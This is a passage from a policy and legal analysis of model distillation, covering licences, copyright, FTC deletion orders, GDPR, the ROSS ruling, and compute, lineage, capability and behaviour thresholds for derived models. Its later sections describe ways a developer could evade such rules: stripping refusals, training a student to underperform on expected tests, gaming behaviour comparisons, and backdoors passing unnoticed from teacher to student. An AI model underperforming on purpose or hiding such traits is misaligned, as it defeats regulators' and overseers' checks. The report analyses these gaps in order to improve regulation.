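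American courts do not always enforce such contracts, even against those who agreed to them, because federal copyright law can override a contract claim that amounts to a claim for copying. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached its terms of service by copying lyrics whose copyright the website did not own. A company accused of distillation could make the same argument as Google. The model's owner could reply that its terms do more than forbid copying, because they restrict what customers build. Neither case involved a language model, so they are only a rough guide.

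### Whether outputs carry copyright

Copyright could close the gap because it also binds people who never agreed to a contract. If a teacher model's answers were copyrighted, anyone copying them into a training set might need a licence, and the owner could attach safety conditions to it. But copyright in most countries requires a human author, as Karim (2026) points out in *Stealing the mind of a machine*. An American appeals court confirmed this requirement in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which concerned a work that listed a machine as its only author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Karim concludes that, under traditional doctrine, training a student model on uncopyrighted answers does not infringe copyright.

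The conclusion does not cover every dataset. A person who rewrites a model's answers may own copyright in the changes, and someone who selects and arranges thousands of them may own copyright in the selection. The answers may also reproduce text that somebody else owns.

Even if a court recognised copyright in the raw answers, most of these developers have given it up. BigScience and Google claim no rights in what users generate with their open models. Anthropic assigns its rights in the outputs to customers who comply with its terms. A customer who breaks the terms may not receive those rights, but Anthropic may not have had any in the first place.

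A licensor's position is stronger for weights, because a fine-tuned copy contains them. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, since training sets the individual numbers rather than a person. If it does, anyone who copies the weights needs the licence, and breaking its conditions could be infringement. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Court of Milan ruling that a company lost its rights under an open-source software licence by failing to comply with it, which made its commercial distribution an infringement. A developer who trains only on a model's answers copies no weights, so they would not need permission to copy them.

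### What the teacher's owner can obtain

Anthropic can suspend an account as soon as it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rules. Suspension stops the customer from collecting more outputs but doesn't affect a student model the customer has already trained.

Under Anthropic's terms, claims for money go to arbitration in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Arbitration is usually private, so published court decisions may not show how often companies enforce such terms. Anthropic's terms also exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

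This limit could make damages small. If a customer bought 151 million answers, the number that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, averaging 2,000 tokens each at a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, the fees would be about $4.5 million. Anthropic could lose much more than that to a successful competitor, but a contract claim could recover no more than the fees. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, and California does not let a contract excuse fraud, so it might not apply to a separate claim over false account details.

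Either side can also ask a court to order the other to do something or to stop. An order to withdraw the student would be more useful to Anthropic than a refund of its own fees, though a court in the student developer's country might not enforce it. Google's older Gemma terms themselves require the user to delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives, including students trained on its outputs, if Google ends the agreement over a breach. The user does not have to recover copies that other people have downloaded.

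Only the teacher model's owner can seek these remedies. If a student model gives medical advice that the licence forbids, a person harmed by it is not a party to the licence and would usually have to rely on other law. If the owner doesn't sue, the restriction has little effect.

### Whether developers keep the terms

Most leading open-weight models have no use restrictions that could pass to a student model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 61.4 per cent of 500 leading models have permissive licences. Another 17.8 per cent have custom licences with use policies, and 3.4 per cent are under the Gemma terms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen, a common teacher in distillation experiments, among the model families without use restrictions.

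Where restrictions do exist, they tend to disappear as developers build on one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces families of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and orders licences by which usually replaces which. Seven of the first eight are versions of the Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licences. When licences change, they generally change from these towards permissive licences or copyleft ones, which, like the GPL, require derived works to keep the same terms.

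Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Licences written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's, carried over in only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, appeared in 321 applications that declared a licence, and 314 of them left out StarCoder's licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a different sample, found that only 0.4 per cent of such steps kept a machine-learning licence.

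These figures come from comparing licence labels, and a changed label does not prove a breach. BigScience, for example, lets people publish derivatives under other licences that include its restrictions. A program that downloads StarCoder when it runs might not distribute the model, so the duty to pass on the licence might not apply. Its developer must still require users to follow the restrictions. The 95.1 per cent survival rate for permissive licences also does not show that developers took care to keep them, because most applications use permissive licences anyway.

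Jewitt and colleagues did not follow chains from teacher models to student models. Licence terms are probably passed on less often in those chains, because a student trained on downloaded answers contains none of the teacher's files and its developer may not know which model wrote the answers. Only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face have any declared training data. Jewitt and colleagues ask publishers to list their training datasets and the datasets' licences on the model's page. If publishers also named the teacher and its licence, researchers could measure how often use restrictions reach a student.

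## Whether unlawful training data taints later models

A licence binds a student model's developer mainly through agreement, but a legal fault in the teacher model's training raises a different problem. The teacher's developer may have collected children's data without their parents' consent, or copied books without permission, and then sold or published the teacher's answers. The student's developer trains on those answers without ever seeing the original data. The question is whether the student's developer must still delete the student, investigate the teacher, or pay the people whose data or work the teacher's developer used.

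The answer differs among US consumer protection law, European data protection law and copyright law. Under data protection and copyright law, a developer's duties depend largely on what the student model retains from the original data.

### Deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete models along with the data used to build them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC had long made companies give up money they gained through deception, and the newer orders treat models as another such gain, according to a Protocol article quoted in Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms*. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a company that deletes only the data keeps much of the benefit, because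 the model is a product of that data.

The orders' wording differs in ways that matter for distillation. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part," from that data. The 2021 order against Everalbum, which had used photos from its storage app to develop face recognition, covers "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric information. A 2022 settlement with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, over a weight-loss app for children, uses almost the same words as the Everalbum order. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case over face recognition that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes that order as covering "any data, models, or algorithms derived in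 whole or in part" from customers' images.

Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model, the teacher, on its users' photos without permission. It then trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs on licensed stock photos. The student is not trained on the users' photos, but those photos shaped the teacher's weights, so the teacher's outputs are data derived partly from them under the Rite Aid wording. The student is derived from those outputs, so the order would probably cover it and any model trained on its outputs.

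The Everalbum wording is narrower. The company could argue that it developed the student "using" stock photos and the teacher's outputs, not the users' biometric information. The FTC would reply that indirect use is still use. Otherwise, a company could distil the model before deleting it and keep most of what the order was meant to remove. The FTC has the better argument where the same company made both models, but these orders are settlements, so no court had to decide what the wording covers.

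It is much harder for the FTC to reach a student model that belongs to another company. An FTC order binds the company that agreed to it and people who knowingly act together with that company. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties that had received its customers' images to delete them and anything derived from them, but an instruction from Rite Aid does not have the force of an FTC order. A company that innocently bought the teacher's outputs would have no duty under the order, and the FTC would need a separate case that the buyer itself acted unfairly or deceptively.

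New orders of this kind look less likely than they did a few years ago. In July 2023, according to Mintz, an FTC official called algorithmic disgorgement a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy. In March 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quoted Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open. Law360 reports that on the same day, the FTC released a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

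In June 2026, the FTC issued an order against an education technology company after a breach exposed the data of more than 10.1 million students. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) lists the remedies as deleting unnecessary data, keeping less in future and improving security. The FTC has also withdrawn an earlier AI order against the writing tool Rytr. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets this as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it acts. The Rytr order is only indirect evidence, because it concerned a service for generating reviews, not the deletion of a model. The FTC's powers are unchanged, and its administrative orders normally last 20 years.

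### The European Data Protection Board's scenarios

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the request of the Irish authority. Part of the opinion covers what happens to a model whose developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it.

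| What happened to the personal data | Who uses the model later | Effect of the original fault |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the model | The developer | The authority decides case by case, partly on whether development and use have separate purposes |
| Still in the model | Another company | That company must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer built the model unlawfully |
| The developer made the model anonymous | Either | The fault does not affect later use, though the GDPR applies to any new personal data |

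The other company has a duty to investigate but does not inherit the developer's liability. It should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and investigate more thoroughly when its use of the model poses greater risks to the people concerned. The Board also says that authorities can order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the model itself.

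Whether a model is anonymous therefore matters a great deal. Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting personal data about people in the training set and of obtaining such data through ordinary prompts, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued a few months earlier that language models do not store personal data, and that unlawful training therefore does not make it unlawful to use the model. The Board did not accept this as a general rule.

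The Board wrote these scenarios about one model, but a student is a separate model with its own training data, so it makes sense to start with the text that passed from teacher to student. If a teacher's answers name real patients and their illnesses, anyone who trains on them is processing personal data and needs their own legal ground, even if the teacher's developer did nothing wrong. If the student can repeat those details, its developer is also in much the same position as the company in the second row of the table, and should find out how the teacher was built.

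The developer's position is much better if the answers are solutions to algebra problems, because the student is then likely to be anonymous with respect to the teacher's data, and the original fault would not affect its use. But the absence of names from the text does not prove that the student is anonymous. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were able to infer from a student alone, in several domains, whether a particular record had been in its teacher's training set. They concluded that distillation on its own gives only limited privacy. If a teacher was trained on the records of people with one disease, knowing that somebody's record was in the set would reveal their diagnosis.

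Differential privacy, a way of adding noise during training, offers a firmer guarantee. A training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible resulting models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including one record can make any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. The same bound holds for anything computed from the teacher without using the data again, so it covers the teacher's answers, a student trained on them, and that student's students. The guarantee is weaker for a person who appears in many records, and it does not cover the student's base model, which may have learned the same person's details from the web. Differential privacy would not make unlawful training lawful, but it could help a developer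 show that little about any one person had passed from the teacher to later models.

Two later European developments address parts of this question, though neither dealt with a distilled student model. In May 2025 a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, because it considered the training lawful. On that view, there was no violation to carry over to later models. In July 2025 the French data protection authority, CNIL, published guidance on how to decide whether a model falls under the GDPR. The process includes trying to extract personal data from the model.

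In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not necessarily for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A developer who received a teacher model's answers with names coded this way could use that argument. The argument would be weaker for a developer who published the student model, since other people might be able to identify the individuals.

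### The training memos in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The closest thing to a ruling on an intermediate dataset comes from a copyright dispute between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a competing search tool that would answer plain-language questions with passages from opinions. Thomson Reuters had refused to license its content to ROSS, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*.

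ROSS hired another company, LegalEase, to write training material. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS then trained its tool on the memos to recognise which passages answer which questions.

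The memos therefore passed on the wording of many headnotes and Westlaw's judgement about which passage supports which point. This is similar to sequence distillation, with Westlaw's editors as the teacher and the memo writers rewording their work. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware noted that LegalEase had told the writers not to simply copy and paste headnotes, but it described ROSS's product as built from memos "which in turn were built from Westlaw headnotes".

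To decide what the writers had copied, the trial judge compared the headnote, the memo's question and the court opinion that the headnote summarised. A question that resembled the opinion could have come from the opinion, which anyone may copy. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose memo questions closely resembled them but differed significantly from the opinions. The judge found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of these headnotes. If each corresponds to one memo, those memos made up about 9 per cent of the training set.

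On appeal, ROSS argued that its use was internal and that its finished tool's outputs did not infringe, according to the questions listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without a licence. ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, to build a direct competitor.

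Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, quotes the court as calling the use "minimally transformative, at best". Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a tool with the same purpose, so the training step in between made little difference. ROSS could also have written its questions from some ten million free opinions, and in the court's words, "ease is not a justification for copying". ROSS said it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court held that even this was more than it needed. That percentage would be about 22,000 headnotes, ten times the number in the judgment.

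The decision weakens the idea that a developer can avoid infringement by having somebody else reword protected text first. It does not hold that everything derived from an infringement is unlawful. The problem was that the memos still contained protected wording when ROSS trained on them. On appeal, ROSS also chose not to dispute that the writers had copied the headnotes or that their copying counted as its own. The court therefore did not have to decide when a developer is responsible for a supplier's copying, which would be a central issue for someone who buys a dataset of chatbot answers from a stranger.

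Commentators already disagree about the ruling. Authors Alliance (2026) says in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Madigan (2026), writing for a copyright owners' group, takes the opposite view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The court stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning in pending cases almost immediately.

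The comparison of texts gives a fairly clear result for distillation. Suppose a teacher's developer copied novels unlawfully and the teacher then writes original solutions to coding problems. A developer who trains a student on those solutions copies nothing from the novels, so the novelists have no claim against that developer under *ROSS*. If the teacher's answers reproduce pages of a novel, however, the dataset contains a copy, and collecting it and training on it may infringe even if the developer did not know the copy was there. Whether the teacher's owner has copyright in the answers is a separate question, and it is doubtful that the owner does.

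### Whether a model can itself be a copy

A student's developer might also be liable for the finished model if the model's weights count as a copy of a protected work. Two European courts reached different results in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts made the models reproduce them. It held that the weights contained copies of the lyrics. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under UK law, because its weights do not store the photographs used to train it.

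Both rulings are first-instance decisions, and the courts applied different laws to different evidence, but both courts judged the model by its contents. On the Munich approach, someone would have to prompt the student to find out whether it can reproduce the lyrics. A student that learned only coding from OpenAI's model would probably be unable to reproduce them and so would contain no copy, even though its teacher did. On the London approach, training on copied photographs is not enough to make even the teacher an infringing copy, so a student trained on the teacher's outputs would be even less likely to be one.

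US law points the same way. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California held that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The later settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. US copyright law also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. That might cover a student model that could write out a protected book on request, but having a teacher model that was trained on the book would not be enough.

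### Fruit of the poisonous tree

People who think a fault should follow the data through every later model sometimes borrow the phrase "fruit of the poisonous tree" from American criminal procedure. If police find a key in an illegal search of a house, and the key opens a locker containing drugs, a court may exclude the drugs, as the fruit of that search, as well as the key. By analogy, an unlawfully trained teacher model is the tree, and the student model is its fruit.

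The criminal rule exists mainly to deter police from breaking the law, by denying them the benefit of doing so. That reasoning applies to a company that trains a student model on the outputs of its own unlawfully trained teacher, and it is close to the FTC's reason for ordering deletion. It applies poorly to an unrelated developer who found the teacher's outputs in a public dataset, because punishing that developer does little to deter the company that collected the original data.

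Even in criminal cases the rule has limits. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court asked whether the police had obtained the evidence by exploiting the illegality or by means distinct enough to remove the taint. Evidence is not excluded merely because the police would not have found it otherwise. Courts also admit evidence that the police obtained from an independent lawful source or would inevitably have found. The developer of a student model could make similar arguments. Much of what a teacher passes on, such as arithmetic or grammar, is available from lawful text, and the student's own data and training also separate it from the original fault.

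The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to extend the rule. In 1921 it let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen, and in 1976 it refused to exclude unlawfully seized evidence from a civil tax case. The rule only keeps evidence out of a trial, whereas applying it to AI by analogy would mean destroying a model that many people may use lawfully.

The most serious difficulty is that a taint with no end point would soon reach almost every model. Suppose that 5 per cent of an original group of models had unlawful training data, and that each later model learns from three models in the generation before it, with no shared ancestors. The share of models with at least one tainted ancestor is

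$$1-(1-0.05)^{3^n}$$

after $n$ generations. That is 14 per cent after one generation, 37 per cent after two, 75 per cent after three and 98 per cent after four. Yet if each teacher contributes equally, the average share of a model's ancestry that is tainted stays at 5 per cent throughout. Real models share many ancestors, which would slow the spread, but they also learn from far more than three sources once their developers collect text from the web. A rule that covers anything derived "in part" from unlawful data works in an order against one named company, because the order itself sets the limit. As a general rule it would condemn nearly everything, including models whose developers had no means of finding out.

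If the taint stopped at the teacher, however, a company that expected a deletion order could distil its model, delete the original and keep using the student. A regulator can prevent this by making the order cover student models and anyone who knowingly helps to make or keep one. The order would not apply to a developer who had trained on the teacher's answers in good faith, but that developer would still be responsible for any personal data or protected text that the student reproduces.

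## Four rules for derived models, applied to one chain

If ancestry alone created duties, they would soon apply to nearly every model, so lawmakers who want duties to extend to derived models have to choose where they stop. Laws and policy proposals use four kinds of rule. A lineage rule depends on which models a student model learned from, a compute rule on how much computation its training took, a capability rule on what it can do, and a behaviour rule on how differently it acts from the model it came from. The same student can be covered under one rule but not another, as a hypothetical chain of three models shows.

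### The chain

A large laboratory trained teacher model A with $5\times10^{26}$ operations. Company B took an open base model that someone else had trained with $6\times10^{24}$ operations and spent another $3\times10^{24}$ training it on A's outputs. Company C, a start-up, took a different open model, which has eight billion weights and was trained with $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations, and fine-tuned it on the outputs of B's model with $10^{21}$ operations.

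*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the cost of $10^{26}$ operations at around 100 million dollars. At that rate, A's training run cost 500 million dollars, B's cost 3 million and C's cost 1,000.

| Rule | Does it cover B? | Does it cover C? |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage: the teacher passed the legal threshold | Yes | Only if B passed it too |
| Lineage: New York's repealed clause | No | No |
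| Compute: the EU's one-third mark | Yes | No |
| Compute: $10^{25}$ operations (EU, systemic risk) | Only if A's training or enough data generation counts | No |
| Compute: $10^{26}$ operations (New York and California) | Only if A's training counts | No |
| Capability | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests |
| Behaviour | Probably | Depends on the measure |

### Lineage

Pistillo and Villalobos would regulate a student whenever its teacher exceeded the legal compute threshold, however little compute the student used. New York's repealed clause also regulated students based on their teachers' compute, but it would have covered neither B nor C. It applied only to students that cost more than 5 million dollars, and the New York State Senate's text counted only the final training run, which cost 3 million for B. C would have been exempt whatever it cost, because the clause covered only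 students of models that had qualified through their own compute.

A lineage rule can cover a case that a compute rule can miss, where a laboratory could train a powerful teacher, never release it, and sell only a cheap student that stays below the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher "incognito" and would count it anyway. A lineage rule is also predictable, since a developer who has chosen a teacher knows before training whether duties will apply to the student.

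But being trained on another model's outputs is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A spelling corrector trained on A's outputs has the same link to A as B has, while C, one step further away, may have learned far more of A's dangerous skills than the corrector did. Extending the rule to every later generation would cover C, but would eventually cover almost everyone.

To enforce the rule, a regulator would need B's training records, invoices for access to A, and the sources of any datasets the developer bought. B's developer could get round a one-generation rule by distilling A into a small throwaway model and training B on that model's answers instead. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, discuss a similar trick, in which a company moves prohibited fine-tuning to a subsidiary. They suggest assigning responsibility to whoever has economic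 control over the work, which would let a regulator treat the developer's two steps as one. This approach would not help if the developer bought the text from an unrelated supplier who did not disclose which model wrote it.

### Compute

B's additional training used $3\times10^{24}$ operations, more than a third of its base model's compute (a third is $2\times10^{24}$), so the EU rules make B the provider of the new model. This adds few safety duties. B has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, but its total of $9\times10^{24}$ operations is just below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and requires safety testing. That total is 9 per cent of the threshold in New York and California.

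The European Commission counts the compute A used to generate B's data, unless the data are public. It does not count the compute used to train A, which would take B's total to about $5.1\times10^{26}$, above every threshold. Suppose B's base model has 70 billion weights, so that $3\times10^{24}$ operations cover about 7 trillion tokens, and that A uses 500 billion weights for each token. If A generated all 7 trillion tokens, that took about $7\times10^{24}$ operations, and B's total is $1.6\times10^{25}$. If A generated 0.9 trillion and B trained on them eight times, the total is $9.9\times10^{24}$, and B has no duty to assess systemic risk. The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error, so B could honestly report the second total as above or below the EU threshold, but the first only as above it.

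The best argument for compute is practical. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, points out that companies roughly allocate compute before training and that auditors can check it afterwards. The Commission gives a formula for such a check:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time they ran, $H$ their peak speed and $U$ the share of that speed they achieved. A thousand chips with a peak of $9.89\times10^{14}$ operations a second, running at half speed, would finish B's training in about 70 days. A regulator could compare that with B's cloud bills.

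However, the compute used to train a student is a poor guide to the abilities it gets from its teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Other changes can also take little compute. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques applied after pre-training improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically took under 1 per cent of the compute used for the original training.

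Pistillo and Villalobos propose dividing the threshold by ten for distilled models. This would bring B under the EU's systemic-risk rules, with their threshold lowered to $10^{24}$, but B would still be just below the lowered US threshold of $10^{25}$. C would be below both. The factor of ten is only a rough guide, because the savings in their examples range from a factor of 2.5 (60 per cent) to a factor of 50, and several examples compare model size rather than training compute.

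For ordinary fine-tuning, they would count the extra compute only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original. They derive this from a scaling law in which a model's test loss $L$ falls slowly as compute $C$ rises:

$$L \propto C^{-0.15}$$

Adding 14.4 per cent more compute lowers the loss by 2 per cent, which they treat as the smallest improvement that is clearly not noise. By the same formula, compute at the EU's one-third mark lowers the loss by 4.2 per cent, and B's extra 50 per cent lowers it by 5.9 per cent. The formula describes ordinary pre-training, so B may have gained much more from a strong teacher's answers. It also does not measure refusals, which a developer can remove with far less than 15 per cent extra compute.

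A developer can stay below a compute threshold by stopping training early, or by shifting work from training to use. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can cut training compute by a factor of about 100. Regulators can respond by updating thresholds. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend regular reviews, and propose that companies notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training. Notification would work well for A but would miss C, whose run involves no pre-training and costs less than a laptop.

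### Capability

A capability rule applies to B just as it would to an equally able model trained from scratch. This is its main attraction, because a model's advice on making a weapon can do the same harm however little the model cost to train. The EU already uses such a rule alongside its compute threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of California's SB 1047 also used one, covering models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations in 2024. No known model had used that many operations by the end of 2024, so a regulator would have had to compare real models with a hypothetical one.

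Whether a student model has safety duties can depend on whether the standard is fixed or relative. Suppose A scores 80 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, B scores 70 and C scores 45. A fixed limit of 60 covers A and B. The EU standard applies to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so it might cover only A. The European Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve, so B could be exempt from duties that applied to an equally capable and equally dangerous model a year earlier. A fixed limit therefore seems better for dangerous skills.

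The difficulty is measuring what a model can do. Its score depends on the tools and instructions it receives. A student can be tested only after it has been trained, so C would have to test its model to find out whether the law requires testing. Public tests can also mislead, since knowledge of a test can pass from teacher to student through answers unrelated to the test. A regulator would need private test questions and evaluators with enough access to try the model with search, code execution and some further training.

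A developer could train the student to do badly on the expected tests, or release it without tools and sell the tools separately. It could also split a dangerous project among several specialised students, each of which looks weak on a general test.

Duties can depend on a model's use as well as its ability. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that a system can move into a stricter EU category when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area. If C sold its model for screening job applicants, the rules for high-risk systems would apply regardless of the teacher model.

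### Behaviour

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, commissioned a study of how to tell when a modified model has become a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose directly comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models. They set no threshold, and their proposal is not the Commission's position.

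Their preferred method gives each model a score for several broad abilities and adds up the differences:

$$d = \sum_i \lvert C_{o,i} - C_{a,i} \rvert$$

where $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's score for ability $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ the altered model's. If B's base model scores 2, 3, 2 and 3 on four abilities, and B scores 4, 4, 3 and 4, the distance is 5. When several developers in turn improve a model, the distances add up. A regulator who compared the latest version with the first could therefore detect a large change that developers had made in small steps, each below the EU's one-third mark.

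The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. Suppose one model gets 80 per cent of four-option questions right and the other 70 per cent. They would agree by chance on 58 per cent, because both would be right on 56 per cent and would pick the same wrong answer on 2 per cent. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.5, halfway between chance agreement and complete agreement.

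Pacchiardi and colleagues favour ability scores because these reflect broad changes and depend less on the choice of test. For safety duties, this preference looks mistaken. Someone who strips B's refusals may leave all four ability scores unchanged, so the measured distance would be zero even though the new model is much more dangerous. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same, but leave this to later work. Comparing individual answers to harmful requests would reveal the change.

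Any measure of distance also treats improvements and harmful changes alike, so a developer who taught a model to refuse more harmful requests could acquire duties for doing so. For a distilled student, the result depends on which model the distance is measured from. Successful distillation may leave B far from its base model and close to A. Distance from the base shows how much training changed B, while distance from A shows how well B imitated its teacher. A student that copied A's abilities without its refusals could still look reassuringly similar to A on most tests.

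The regulator would need to run both models on the same questions, ideally with access to their output probabilities. A developer could prepare for this comparison by training the student to answer the standard questions as the original does. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor unless the questions included its trigger.

### A combined test

Williams and colleagues propose a test that combines parts of several rules. A company that modifies someone else's model would have duties only if the original model is already regulated and the company either knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or has another reason to think the risk could be unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute, which they suggest might start at 10 per cent of the legal threshold. A company that meets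 these conditions would have to register and show either that its changes do not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has dealt with the risk.

The test was designed for fine-tuning and fits distillation awkwardly. If the original model is B's base, it is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and B has no duties. If the original is A, B has not altered any safeguards, because A still has all of them and B has built a separate model without them. B's compute is more than a tenth of the EU threshold but less than a tenth of the American one, so the compute part of the test also gives different results under the two thresholds. Lawmakers could fix most of this by treating a regulated teacher as an original model and by asking whether the student lacks safeguards that its teacher had.

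### Who could prevent the harm

None of the four rules settles which company should do what. According to Williams and colleagues, the problem is that the original developer cannot predict every later change, and later developers may not know enough about the model they started from. In the chain, the laboratory that made A knows most about A's training, and only company C has C's finished model.

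If C's model readily explains how to steal someone's identity, C could discover this cheaply. At the rate used above, running 5,000 test prompts through a model with eight billion weights would cost less than a dollar, and having a larger model grade the answers would add a few dollars. Choosing the prompts and checking the grades would take longer. If a backdoor in A reached C through B, C is unlikely to find it without a suspected trigger. The laboratory has a better chance, as does B, which knows what prompts it sent to A.

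This is a reason for A's developer to disclose known biases and triggers. A single notice could help every company that trains on A's outputs. The developer could also list which of A's safeguards are filters outside the network, so that nobody expects a student to inherit them. But the developer may not know about a hidden trait, and publishing the details of a trigger could help attackers before anyone has repaired the affected students.

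A record-keeping rule from food law could help get such warnings to the right people. Williams and colleagues describe an EU rule that requires each food business to be able to identify whom it bought a product from and whom it supplied. They suggest that developers who modify models could keep similar records. C would record that its training text came from B, and B that its text came from A, so a regulator could trace a fault in either direction without any company knowing the whole chain. The records would not cover text that a developer found on the open web.

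A data supplier, such as a company that sells A's answers as a dataset, can label the data with the teacher's name, the date, the prompts and any filtering. Governments could also require suppliers to check their buyers, as the EU does for chemicals used to make explosives. This is harder to justify for text, because it would push laboratories to store and search customers' conversations, and because free datasets have no buyers to check.

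Developers already do some of this voluntarily. Williams and colleagues report that, by early 2025, many developers said they monitored customers' activity, limited fine-tuning and left a margin for later improvements when assessing a model's capabilities. Monitoring might reveal someone collecting answers to train a student model, but the other two measures apply only to the developer's own model. When a company distils its own model, it may rely partly on the teacher's safety assessment, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer.

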